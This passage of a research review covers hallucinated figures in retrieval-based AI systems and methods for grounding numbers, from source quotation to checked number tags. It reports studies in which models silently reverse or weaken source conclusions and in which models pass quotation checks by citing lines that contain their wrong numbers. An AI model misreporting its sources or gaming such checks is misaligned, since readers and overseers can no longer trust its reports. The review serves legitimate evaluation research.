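A reader sees only a wrong number in each case. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to know what text the model received.

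### The same model with and without sources

The cleanest comparison uses short factual questions. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), do Rosario, Younes and Pires collected one web document for each of 1,000 such questions. They put the questions to OpenAI's gpt-5.4 three times, with and without a search tool for those documents.

| gpt-5.4 | Right | Declined to answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without documents | 28.6% | 16.0% | 55.4% |
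| With documents | 94.8% | 3.3% | 1.9% |

This is a large improvement, but the conditions favored retrieval. The researchers had gathered the documents specifically to answer these questions, and 982 of the 1,000 contained the answer. The study measured whether answers were true and did not report a separate rate for numerical answers.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report released with the model, reports similar comparisons for long answers, with web browsing on and off. One widely repeated result is that browsing cut the older model o3's share of wrong claims from 24.2% to 5.7%. The card's charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, show that this result is for biographies only.

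| Wrong claims in answers about | o3, browsing off | o3, browsing on | gpt-5-thinking, off | gpt-5-thinking, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad concepts | 5.9% | 4.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Specific people, places and other objects | 7.9% | 5.1% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Notable people's lives | 24.2% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Browsing helped o3 much less with concepts, perhaps because it had learned more about them in training. The newer model made fewer errors without browsing than o3 made with it. One weakness of the test is that o3 graded all the answers, including its own.

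o3 did worse on prompts typical of real ChatGPT use, even with browsing. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 12.7% of o3's claims contained an error and 22.0% of its answers contained a major one. The rates for gpt-5-thinking were 4.5% and 4.8%. A model graded these answers too, and people who checked its verdicts agreed with 75% of them.

OpenAI's later *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that with browsing on, fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong in each of five fields, including finance and law. But *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) found that 35.6% of the same model's claims about law were hallucinated, even with web search.

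OpenAI's grader looked for factual errors, whereas *HalluHard* required a citation for factual claims and failed a claim if the cited source did not exist, had the wrong details or did not support it. A true claim with a bad citation therefore passes OpenAI's test but fails *HalluHard*. The *HalluHard* questions were also deliberately hard, and each conversation included two follow-up questions.

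| Hallucination rate in *HalluHard* | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law (claims) | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research (claims) | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines (claims) | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming (whole answers) | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |

The paper's averages across all four rows fall from 60.0% to 30.2% for Opus and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2, but they combine percentages of claims with percentages of answers. In the three subjects scored by claim, the rate fell from 71.5% to 30.6% for Opus and from 60.9% to 45.7% for GPT-5.2. Search did not clearly help GPT-5.2 in law or Opus in programming.

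### When the search misses the passage

The legal study by Das and colleagues shows how much can depend on the retriever, the software that picks the passages. It combined four models with two retrievers. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question, while E5 compares numerical representations of the passages' and question's meaning. The systems answered 149 questions in English about the GDPR and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. The table gives the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim.

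| Model | GDPR, BM25 | GDPR, E5 | Civil code, BM25 | Civil code, E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 48.3% | 45.8% | 32.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1% | 21.5% | 41.1% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 20.1% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 36.2% | 8.3% | 22.0% |

Das and colleagues rate GPT-5 with BM25 as the most reliable system. It also had the lowest claim-level rates, 1.5% on the GDPR and 1.2% on the civil code. Switching the retriever from BM25 to E5 made GPT-5 worse on both bodies of law but GPT-4 better on both.

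GPT-4 improved on the GDPR because it wrote less. With E5, it made about half as many claims per answer (6.9 instead of 13.5), and the share of claims that were hallucinated barely changed (2.9% to 3.0%). GPT-5's answers also became much shorter, but the share of its claims that were hallucinated rose from 1.5% to 5.6%.

One reason to doubt the ranking is that two of the study's reported rates are inconsistent. The broader rate counts claims that the evidence contradicts or fails to support, while the stricter rate counts only those it contradicts. The stricter rate therefore cannot be higher, yet for GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code it is 16.6% of answers, twice the broader 8.3%. The paper does not explain this.

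The other reason is a follow-up test on 142 questions written by a legal expert, half on the GDPR and half on the civil code. GPT-5 with BM25 now hallucinated in 22.5% of GDPR answers and 33.8% of civil code answers, the latter matching the rate for the much weaker Llama with E5. GPT-4 with E5 did best, at 4.2% and 8.5%. Das and colleagues conclude that the system rankings held up, but the ranking of their top system did not.

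The study also doesn't report how often each retriever found the right passage, so it shows that changing the retriever changes the error rate, but not how many hallucinations resulted from a missed passage. All its rates are for claims in general, with none specific to numerical claims.

Do Rosario and colleagues tested more directly what happens when the search has nothing to find. Eighteen of their questions had no answer in the document collection, so a grounded system should have declined to answer them. They put each question to three commercial products three times, for 54 attempts per product.

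| Product | Attempts answered | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini with File Search | 53 of 54 | 33 |
| OpenAI's gpt-5.4 with file search | 12 of 54 | 6 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 9 of 54 | 6 |

Even the correct answers were unfaithful to the documents, because they came from the models' training. The Gemini product attached retrieved text to almost every answer, so a user could easily have mistaken a remembered fact for a sourced one. When the collection lacked the information, 20 of the product's 53 answers (38%) were wrong, compared with about 2% when the collection contained it.

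CustomGPT.ai tended to do the opposite, declining 289 times when the collection held the answer. Of those responses, 258 had no citations. The researchers, who work for CustomGPT.ai, infer that its search returned nothing in those cases. If they are right, the search missed about 9% of the available answers. But a response that declines to answer may lack a citation because it makes no claim that needs one.

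### When the model has the source but misreports it

The same product test gives a rough upper limit on misreading. Leaving aside the 18 unanswerable questions, CustomGPT.ai gave 64 wrong answers out of about 3,000 and Gemini gave 70, or roughly 2% each. Nearly all of these wrong answers came with retrieved sources. The paper extends the 2% to "every RAG system" it tested, although OpenAI's product did not show whether it had retrieved anything for a given answer.

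Attached sources do not always contain the answer, so some of the 2% must come from searches that returned the wrong text, and some may come from the model's memory. In earlier pilot runs, the researchers did inspect the retrieved text and found the right answer there in a third of CustomGPT.ai's failures, which included needless refusals as well as wrong answers.

Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *K-FinHallu*, controlled the retrieved text instead. They gave 404 questions from conversations about Korean finance to each of two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, along with retrieved passages that in most cases included the one with the answer. A judging model classified 3.5% of GPT-4o's responses and 5.2% of Gemini's as contradicting the passages, adding unsupported material or missing the point of the question.

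GPT-4o's rate is lower because it declined to answer 186 times when the passages contained the answer. That leaves at most 218 responses that could contain such an error, and 14 did, a rate of at least 6.4%.

With web search, a model can find the right source but be unable to read it, a problem that these tests avoid. Fan, Delsad and colleagues separated claims with a faulty reference from claims that the cited source did not support. The table shows both rates for their research questions, and a claim can count toward both.

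| Failure | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source does not exist or has wrong details | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Source does not support the claim | 83.9% | 29.5% | 73.8% | 51.6% |

Search removed about four-fifths of the faulty references for both models. It removed 65% of the unsupported claims for Opus but only 30% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's higher rate of unsupported claims may partly reflect sources it couldn't read. It cited more research papers, while Opus cited more encyclopedias. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found.

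In one of their examples, a model cited the right paper for SimpleQA, a set of test questions, but said the questions covered "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. The team's automated judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of such content decisions, in a sample of just over 120 claims from ten answers.

### When the model overrides the source

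A model can also have the right passage, understand it and still report something else. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 940 pairs of invented research reports. The reports in each pair were identical except that one reached a conclusion the model would accept and the other reached a conflicting one. Models summarized each report in one sentence. The measure was the share of faithful summaries for the acceptable reports minus the share for the conflicting ones. This gap would be zero for a model that reported sources regardless of its own beliefs.

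The gap was positive for all 22 model versions, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. It was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which summarized about 99% of the acceptable reports faithfully but only 66.7% of the conflicting ones. Larger models tended to do worse, with a gap of 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26.1 for the 70B version. All three of these models are well behind current ones.

The researchers trace much of the gap to the training that follows a model's initial training on text. For the open model Tulu 3 70B, the gap was 4.2 points after training on example answers and rose to 31.2 after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favor the better one. On reports with unsafe or socially sensitive conclusions, the share of summaries that stated the opposite conclusion without disclosing the change rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

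According to the paper's subtitle, alignment training causes models to "silently override" their sources, but many of the failures the paper reports were not silent. On the sensitive reports, Claude Sonnet refused to summarize 46.6% and reversed only 1.3%. A refusal is unhelpful, but it does not mislead anyone about what the source contains.

Second, safety training explains only part of the effect. When the researchers trained their own versions of Llama 3.1 8B without safety examples, the overall gap after preference training fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. Faithfulness improved by 7.5 points on the sensitive reports but worsened slightly on reports about facts and mathematics. The researchers attribute the problem with factual and mathematical claims to the model's reliance on its own knowledge.

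The study gives no separate rate for altered figures, and its nearest category combines mathematics with false statements of fact. When 19 open models answered a question about each report instead of summarizing it, the average gap was 9.5 points in that category and 30.6 on the sensitive reports. The instructions for the judging model include an example of a summary that changes a probability from 0.9 to 0.14, but no tested model wrote it.

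The gap was close to zero on subjects where models had no firm belief, such as open scientific questions. By that logic, a model should be unlikely to override a small company's revenue figure. It would be more likely to override a trial result that contradicts a well-known earlier one, although the study did not test real trials.

Telling the model to report only what the document states, without adding its own judgment, does not reliably fix the problem. The instruction raised faithfulness on the conflicting reports by a median of 8.8 points across 15 models, but five got worse. Gemma 3 12B lost 6.6 points overall. Without the instruction, it had often reported a disputed claim accurately and added a separate note of disagreement, which counted as faithful. The instruction ruled out such notes.

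Changing the training worked better. Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt the preference pairs to favor the faithful summary of a conflicting report, and the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

The invented reports were written to sound authoritative. When asked for plain summaries of 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, seven models were unfaithful to 37% to 46% of the posts. The unfaithful summaries nearly always weakened the claim instead of reversing it. Of 4,592 summaries, including those written after step-by-step reasoning, only two stated the opposite without flagging the change.

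### How many of the errors are wrong numbers

Cho and colleagues give the only count of number errors in these studies, in an appendix describing a field test of a Korean financial chatbot with retrieval. The other studies measure claims or answers of all kinds.

Human assessors reviewed 2,265 of the chatbot's answers and flagged 960 as faulty. The faults included hallucinations, but also outdated reference documents, answers that needed trimming and poor handling of attempts to manipulate the chatbot. Experts then inspected 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed hallucinations in 224, or 51.6%. Cho and colleagues applied that share to all 960:

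960 × 0.516 ≈ 495 answers, and 495 ÷ 2,265 ≈ 21.9%

The 21.9% is therefore an estimate that rests on two assumptions. The first is that the 434 inspected answers were typical of the 960 flagged answers, although the paper does not say how the researchers chose them. If none of the other 526 contained a hallucination, the rate would be 9.9%, and if all of them did, 33.1%. The second assumption is that the assessors missed no hallucinations among the 1,305 answers they did not flag. Any they missed would raise the rate.

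| Confirmed problem | Cases | Share of 224 |
|---|---|---|
| Added details or opinions that the passages did not support | 82 | 36.6% |
| Answered although the passages lacked the answer | 65 | 29.0% |
| Contradicted the passages or the earlier conversation | 45 | 20.1% |
| Answered a different question | 21 | 9.4% |
| Refused although the passages had the answer | 11 | 4.9% |

Number errors account for 22 of the 45 contradictions and 9.8% of all confirmed cases. By the same extrapolation, about 49 of the 2,265 answers, or 2.1%, contain a number error. This rate cannot be compared with the one wrong number in 20 from the annual-report summaries, because it is per answer and the paper does not report how many numbers the chatbot gave.

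The 22 cases may also leave out some distorted figures. The classification treats a number error as a contradiction of the source, so an invented fee with no counterpart in the passages could count as an unsupported detail instead. A correct interest rate attached to the wrong kind of loan could count as a misunderstood financial term, a separate group with 11 cases.

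## Requiring the model to quote its source

If a model has to quote a passage from its source beside each claim, the reader can compare the two without opening the source. Software can also confirm with a simple text search that the quotation appears in the source, but confirming that it supports the claim is much harder.

### GopherCite

The AI laboratory DeepMind built GopherCite, an early system of this kind, from its language model Gopher in 2022. For each question, it ran a Google search, then wrote a claim, the title of a document and a quotation from it. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) had people rate whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. The researchers trained GopherCite on well-rated answers, and trained a second model to predict the ratings and pick the best of up to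 64 candidate answers.

After the first stage of training, the largest model copied its quotations perfectly about 75% of the time. The software could close the gap by blocking any text that was not in the document. The best versions gave plausible and supported answers to 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that called for an explanation.

Forcing exact quotations did little without the training. When the researchers only showed Gopher a few examples and restricted its quotations to the document's text, 20.7% of its explanations were plausible and supported. When software instead attached the passages most similar to what Gopher had written, 42.1% were.

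DeepMind's announcement, *GopherCite* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), describes asking two models how many times Lake Placid had hosted the Winter Olympics. Gopher listed 1932, 1936 and 1980. GopherCite answered "two" and quoted a Wikipedia sentence that gave 1932 and 1980. But when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan, so its answer was false even though it matched the source.

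GopherCite wrote the claim before the quotation, so the quotation could support a figure in the claim but could not influence which figure the model wrote.

### Three ways to get exact quotations

FullCite extends the requirement to every claim in a longer answer. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, follow each claim with a document identifier and an exact passage. They compared three versions:

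- **Instruction.** The prompt asks for exact passages, but nothing enforces this.
- **Constrained decoding.** Software restricts which tokens the model can write next.
- **Repair.** The model writes its own version of the passage, and software replaces it with the most similar passage in the cited document if the two share at least 70% of their words.

Suppose the report of the invented trial contains the sentence "On the drug, 36 people (30%) reported side effects". Constrained decoding would work as follows:

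1. The model writes a claim in its own words.
2. When the model starts a citation, the software allows only the fixed format and a document identifier.
3. Inside the passage, the software allows only tokens that continue the document's own text. After "On the drug," the model can write "36" but not "35".
4. The passage ends after 20 to 512 characters, and the model moves on to the next claim.
5. If the output breaks the rules at any point, the software restarts the whole answer at a higher temperature, up to three times. If every attempt fails, it returns "Cannot answer using provided documents."

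The restriction does not apply to the claim itself, so a model could write that 35 people reported side effects and then quote a sentence that gives the number as 36. The temperature starts at 0.7 and rises by 0.5 with each restart, which also makes the wording of the claims more random and may make such errors more likely. The study did not measure this.

The table gives results on three question sets: ASQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and ExpertQA (32 fields). All scores run from 0 to 100. The passage score measures overlap with the passages marked as the right evidence, and the answer scores measure how closely the answers match reference answers.

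| Measure | Instruction | Constrained | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage score, ASQA (Qwen / Gemma) | 12.8 / 12.4 | 55.1 / 30.0 | 61.9 / 41.8 |
| Passage score, BioASQ (Qwen / Gemma) | 6.2 / 28.8 | 17.4 / 20.8 | 24.2 / 20.9 |
| Passage score, ExpertQA (Qwen / Gemma) | 5.6 / 16.0 | 27.2 / 27.3 | 28.4 / 30.1 |
| Answer score, ASQA | 26.7 | 12.5 | 15.3 |
| Answer score, BioASQ short facts | 42.2 | 52.3 | 52.6 |
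| Answer score, BioASQ yes/no | 81.8 | 63.9 | 69.5 |
| Refusals, ASQA | 0.2% | 56.6% | 41.7% |
| Refusals, BioASQ | 0.0% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Refusals, ExpertQA | 0.1% | 17.6% | 17.9% |

Repair found the right passage more often than constrained decoding in every test, and both did better than instruction alone except with Gemma on BioASQ, where instruction alone did best. Neither form of enforcement eliminated the bias toward citing earlier documents. On BioASQ, where the model received five documents, more than 80% of citations pointed to the first two with all three methods.

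Enforcement improved short factual answers in biomedicine but worsened answers on ASQA and on yes/no questions. Yeginbergen and colleagues discount the yes/no result because, with instruction alone, the models often gave no citation for these questions. But an uncited answer can still be right, so enforcement seems to have reduced accuracy somewhat.

The main measured drawback was refusals. The citation scores probably leave out refused questions. On ASQA, the two models' scores for citing the right document averaged 57 with constrained decoding, which would be impossible if the 56.6% of questions that were refused had scored zero. If so, the improvement in citations applies to fewer than half of the ASQA questions. The paper does not report how much time or computing the method takes, but a restart means writing the whole answer again.

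A simpler method is to write the answer first and then search the documents for matching sentences. It got passage scores of 75.1 on ASQA and 32.7 on ExpertQA, better than any version of FullCite.

Repairing a quote can leave a wrong number in the claim it supports. If a model misquotes the trial's sentence with 35 in place of 36, the two versions share eight of their ten distinct words, or 80%. The software then replaces the misquote with the true sentence but leaves the claim of 35 people unchanged. It records a valid citation, although a careful reader can spot the conflict between the claim and the quote.

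### Exact quotations that do not support the claim

A quotation can match the source exactly and still not support the sentence beside it. For example, a summary of the invented trial could state that 30% of all patients on the drug report side effects, and quote "30%" from the report. Everyone in the trial was over 65, so the claim contains a scope error. FullCite's 20-character minimum would rule out "30%" alone, but the full sentence about 36 people would pass, and it does not mention age either.

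In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 questions from four clinical guidelines and attach an exact quotation to every clinical claim. Software checked the wording, allowing for small formatting differences and ellipses, and an AI judge then decided whether the quotations supported the whole claim. The table gives results for six of the models, as shares of each model's claims.

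| Model | With an exact quotation | Fully supported by it | Fully supported after a search for missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most of the 14 models quoted exactly for over 90% of their claims without any constraint on their output. For capable models, a clear instruction therefore mostly solves the problem that constrained decoding addresses. The instruction must be clear, however. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) asked models for parents' own words but did not ask for exact copies, and only 46.9% of GPT-5.4's quotations from ten interviews were exact. The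 model also needs the source text. In *GRACE* (2026), a study of questions about Canadian law, two small models produced many more untraceable quotations when they did not have the statute.

Most of the evidence missing from Claude Opus 5's quotations was in the guideline sections it had received, so the 37.1% does not mean that the rest of its claims were wrong. Both examples in the paper involve numbers. Claude Opus 5 recommended 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks of pregnancy, but its quotation gave the dose and not the 12 weeks. GLM-5.2 gave doses for two statins and a cholesterol reduction of at least 50%, but its quotation named the drugs without any of these numbers.

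Few claims widened the population, as the sentence about all patients did. Across all 14 models, the judge found this error in 115 of 7,049 claims with an exact quotation, or 1.6%. That may be an undercount, because each faulty claim received only one label. Two of the researchers also labeled 70 cases, and their verdicts agreed closely with the judge's.

When Zhang and colleagues told the models that their quotations had to support every point of a claim, most models did better, but there was still a gap between how often the quotations were exact and how often they supported the claim.

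### Checking the evidence before the final answer

A checker can also test for support while the answer is still in preparation. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, built a framework that does this. It shares only its name with the 2026 VeriCite dataset of citation errors. The checker is a model trained to judge whether a statement follows from a passage, and the framework uses it in two of three stages:

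1. The model drafts an answer from five retrieved passages, with citations. The software drops every statement that does not follow from the passages it cites.
2. The model considers each passage separately, decides whether it is useful and, if so, answers the question from that passage alone. The software again drops unsupported statements and adds a citation to the rest.
3. The model combines the surviving statements into a final answer, with instructions to keep their meaning.

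Qian and colleagues tested five open models on four sets of questions. Compared with simply asking for citations, the framework raised the models' average citation scores from 44–50 to 50–59 out of 100. Average correctness changed by less than one point.

Much of the gain in citation score came from the checks. Without them, Llama 3 8B's citation score on ASQA fell from 77.7 to 68.9, while the correctness of its answers stayed at 41.6. Some of that difference may be circular, because the standard citation score, like the checks, relies on a model that judges whether statements follow from passages.

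The last stage is the weak point for numbers, because the framework does not check the combined answer. The model could still merge two verified statements into a sentence that attributes the drug group's 30% to the placebo group.

The study also tested a method that reduces each passage to exact extracts before the model writes. This lowered average correctness and citation scores for all five models compared with using the full passages. An extract can leave out the sentence that explains a figure.

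### Tracing one figure back to the source

Quoting the source for every claim gives readers a lot of text they may not need. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) instead lets a reader select a phrase in a finished answer and request its source. A model first rewrites the phrase as a sentence that makes sense by itself, then finds the exact words in the source that support it.

The rewriting step is essential for numbers. A reader who selects "30% reported side effects" in a summary of the invented trial needs evidence about older adults on the drug, a group the summary may have named two sentences earlier. Without the rewriting, the search could return any 30% in the report.

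In news summaries, this cut the average amount of source text to read from about 1,680 content words to 32. But the shorter text often lacked part of the evidence. The researchers checked 20 examples by hand for each setting:

| Task | Supported by the full documents | Supported by the selected words |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 91.5% | 39.0% |
| Long answers to questions | 90.9% | 59.5% |

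The selected words often left out the broader subject. In one case, the model selected the words about the "issues" in a confirmation hearing, but not those identifying it as a Supreme Court hearing. A similar error with a number would be selecting the 30% but not the age group it applies to. Hirsch and colleagues did not report results for numbers separately, and used software to simulate the readers' selections.

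Each request also requires extra calls to a model, often with the full documents as input. A method that chooses the source passages before writing the answer made these later calls about ten times shorter, but made the prompts for writing the answer 90% longer.

### Wrong numbers with genuine quotations

A model can give a wrong number with a genuine quotation. Nandula (2026), in *Show Your Work*, measured how often this happens by asking ten small open models 1,000 questions each about figures in recent company filings. For each question, the models received three pages and had to return the value, its scale (such as millions), the page number and the exact line. Software checked that the quotation was on the page and contained the value.

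Across the ten models, 5,293 correct and 944 wrong answers to answerable questions passed every check, so about 15% of those that passed were wrong. The share ranged from 5% for Qwen3.5-9B to 32% for OLMo-3-7B. Another 73 answers passed even though the pages did not contain the requested figure.

| What was wrong | Share of the 944 |
|---|---|
| Scale or unit | 57% |
| Another period or column in the right line | 30% |
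| Wrong item | 13% |

The check cannot catch the first two kinds of error because the model has quoted the right line. In one case, a line from a Bank of America filing contained four figures for the net change in derivatives. Qwen3.5-9B answered −2,874 million, but the answer key gave 3,145 million, from another column. A heading usually shows whether a table is in thousands or millions, but the quoted line leaves it out. Nandula suggests also requiring models to quote the column heading and the statement of units, and having software check how they relate to the figure.

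Telling a model that its answer had failed a check and letting it retry raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points. Retrying never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed, and significantly increased it for four models. Microsoft's Phi-4 retried 177 answers, and 16 of them became wrong answers that passed. A model can pass the check by finding a line that contains its wrong number. Letting the models reason before answering worked better, and all five ranked models that had this option produced fewer wrong answers that passed.

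### Numbers with and without a quotation requirement

No experiment seems to have compared how often summaries contain wrong numbers with and without a quotation requirement. Every condition in Nandula's study included quotations, and the other studies do not count numerical errors separately from other errors.

The closest comparison involves data extraction rather than summarization. In *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen-plus extract 76 fields, 32 of them numeric, from Chinese records of satellite tests. They used five versions of the text and ran each model with and without an instruction to quote the source for every value.

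Accuracy was already close to perfect, and the instruction hardly changed it. Each model's average score moved by less than 0.3 points out of 100. The individual numerical errors did change, in both directions:

- **An error that became less common.** The records set a limit of 65 g on the satellite part's response to vibration (g is a unit of acceleration). Without quotations, Qwen-plus also reported 65 g as the threshold for aborting the test in all five versions, although the records give no such threshold. With quotations, it did so in two.
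- **New errors.** In a version of the text that gave accelerations in meters per second squared, Qwen-plus had converted them to g correctly without quotations. With quotations, it copied four of them unconverted and labeled them g, so that 8 g became 78.5 g.

The new errors may occur because asking for exact copying discourages a model from converting units. The evidence is thin, because each condition ran once and Qwen-plus sometimes gave different answers for one or two fields when the researchers repeated a request.

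Wu and colleagues then deleted any value that failed a check against its quotation. A basic check of numbers and units caught the unconverted accelerations but missed the false abort threshold, because the quoted sentence contained "65 g". Only a special rule that looked for words about aborting removed it. The checks deleted 61 fields, of which 8 were wrong and 53 were right. Most of the correct fields failed because the model had shortened a quotation or left part of it out.

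## Keeping the model from writing the number itself

A model that has to quote its source can still write a different figure in its own sentence. Since 2020, researchers have tried to prevent this with software that picks among finished summaries, inserts the figures, or checks each figure before it is shown. The later systems can prevent copying errors in the numbers they cover, but the model still writes the words around those numbers.

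### Choosing among finished summaries

HERMAN, the filter for news summaries mentioned earlier, works on text that another model has already written. The summarizers of that time kept several likely versions of a summary and normally output the most probable one. Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020), in *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, trained a small network to score each version by how well the article supported its quantities. HERMAN output the highest-scoring version.

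The training data came from BBC articles and their one-sentence introductions. The original introduction counted as supported. To create an unsupported version, software replaced its quantities with others of the same type from the article, such as one date with another. The replacements therefore always appeared in the article, even when the original quantities did not, which was often. About 55% of the introductions contained a quantity, but fewer than 16% of those in the test set had one that also appeared in the article. Training taught the network to accept some figures that the article may not have supported.

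The network classified about 80% of test summaries correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhao and colleagues tested the re-ranking by measuring how many words the chosen summaries shared with the BBC's introductions. For the summarizer BART, re-ranking raised the share of a summary's words that also appeared in the introduction from 41.5% to 43.5%. Choosing the shortest version instead raised it to 47.0%, so a higher score on this measure is weak evidence that the numbers are more accurate.

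Three volunteers also compared the original summaries of 37 articles with HERMAN's re-ranked ones. All three agreed on 19, preferring the re-ranked summary for 12 and the original for 7, a split that could easily be due to chance. In 21 of the trials, at least two volunteers considered both summaries equally unfaithful, and re-ranking cannot help if every version has a wrong number.

One of HERMAN's 12 wins was still a context mismatch. The article reported that the UK's insurance premium tax would rise from 6% to 9.5%. The original summary had car insurance premiums rising "by 9%", and HERMAN chose a version with "by 9.5%". In the article, 9.5% is the new tax rate, not the increase in premiums.

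### Filling in values from a data table

*Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) presents SymGen, a method that spares the model from copying values. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received structured data, such as the statistics of a basketball game, and wrote the name of a data field wherever its value belonged in the text. A parsing program then replaced each field name with its value.

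Suppose the data for the invented trial has a field *drug_cases* with the value 36 and a field *drug_total* with the value 120. SymGen would work as follows:

1. The model writes "On the drug, [*drug_cases*] people reported side effects, or [100 × *drug_cases* ÷ *drug_total*]%."
2. The parser looks up both fields and calculates 100 × 36 ÷ 120 = 30.
3. The reader sees "On the drug, 36 people reported side effects, or 30%." Hovering over a number shows which fields it came from.

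In the paper's basketball example, the parser calculates a half-time score by adding the points from the first two quarters. The arithmetic is reliable, but the model still chooses the formula. If that formula divided the 36 cases by all 240 participants, the parser would correctly calculate 15%, but the sentence would give the wrong rate for people on the drug.

Leaving the arithmetic to software helped when the numbers were large. On 200 school mathematics problems with numbers of up to seven digits, GPT-4 solved 75% with SymGen and 64% when it reasoned in ordinary text. With the original, smaller numbers, it solved 95% either way.

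Three of the researchers checked the references in summaries of 20 basketball games. They judged that 99.8% of GPT-3.5's references and 99.5% of GPT-4's pointed to the right field. A simple program instead searched the finished text for each value in the data and linked every match to that value's field. Its links were right 35% and 46% of the time, respectively, because many fields in a basketball table hold the same number.

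In up to 4% of texts, depending on the model and task, the parser could not resolve at least one reference and printed "undefined" in its place. This error is easier to notice than a wrong number.

The researchers also had 60 people compare summaries with the game statistics. Some summaries contained a planted error, made by pointing one reference to a different field whose value differed by no more than two. When people could hover over a number to see its field, they took 20% less time on average and felt 5% more confident in their answers, but they were no more likely to identify the faulty summaries.

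### Fetching values from a database

SymGen needs someone to supply the right data. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a system that finds the data itself. They trained two of Google's Gemma models to write a short question beside each statistic in an answer. Software sent each question to Data Commons, Google's collection of public statistics, and displayed the result next to the model's own figure.

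The fetched value was right about 58% of the time, compared with 5% for the smaller model's own figures and 17% for the larger model's. In 27% to 33% of cases, the fetched value and the model's own figure were both wrong. The software copied the database's values exactly, but the database often returned a related statistic instead of the one that belonged in the sentence. These rates cover only the questions that returned a value, about a quarter of the total.

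### Proof-Carrying Numbers

Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposed a different division of labor. The model writes the number, but the software that displays the answer checks it first. Solatorio works at the World Bank, and the paper's example is the growth of the Philippine economy in 2024:

1. The database returns a record with an identifier, the indicator (GDP growth), the country (the Philippines), the year (2024), the value (5.7), the unit (percent) and other details such as the version of the dataset.
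2. The model writes its answer and puts each number inside a tag that names a record.
3. The display software looks up the record and compares its value with the tagged number, using a rule that the developer or data provider has set.
4. The software displays the number as verified, bare or flagged.

A verified number passed the check and appears with a mark that links to the record. A flagged number has a tag but failed the check, and appears with a warning. A bare number has no tag and appears without a mark.

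| Rule | What it accepts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The same value | 5.7% for a record of 5.7% |
| Rounded | Values that are equal after rounding | 6% for 5.7%, when rounding to whole numbers |
| Alias | The same value on another permitted scale | 2.5 thousand for 2,500 |
| Tolerance | A value within a set distance, with a word such as "about" | "About 31%" for 30%, with a tolerance of 5% |

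The tolerance rule is stricter than the 5% rule in the Quantity Hallucination Index, which accepts a plain "31%" for 30%. Choosing a suitable rule is difficult. In the paper's demonstration, the exact rule flagged the model's reasonable 5.69% because the database held 5.69201612823412%.

The rounding rule, as printed, can be too lenient because it rounds both numbers before comparing them. With rounding to whole numbers, a model could write 6.4% for a record of 5.7% and still get a verified mark, because both round to 6. Rounding only the record's value would prevent this. The printed alias rule has a similar gap. It does not require the word "thousand" to appear in the text, so a plain "2.5" could be accepted as 2,500. Scale and unit errors like this were the most common kind in Nandula's test of genuine quotations with wrong numbers.

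### What the proofs guarantee

Solatorio proves several properties of the system:

- Every verified number matches a record under the chosen rule.
- Every number that the model tags with an existing record and that satisfies the rule gets the verified mark.
- A number never gets the mark if it has no tag, names a record that does not exist or fails the check.
- A stricter rule never adds a verified mark, and a looser one never removes one.
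- The model cannot forge the mark by typing a check mark, because only the display software can award it.

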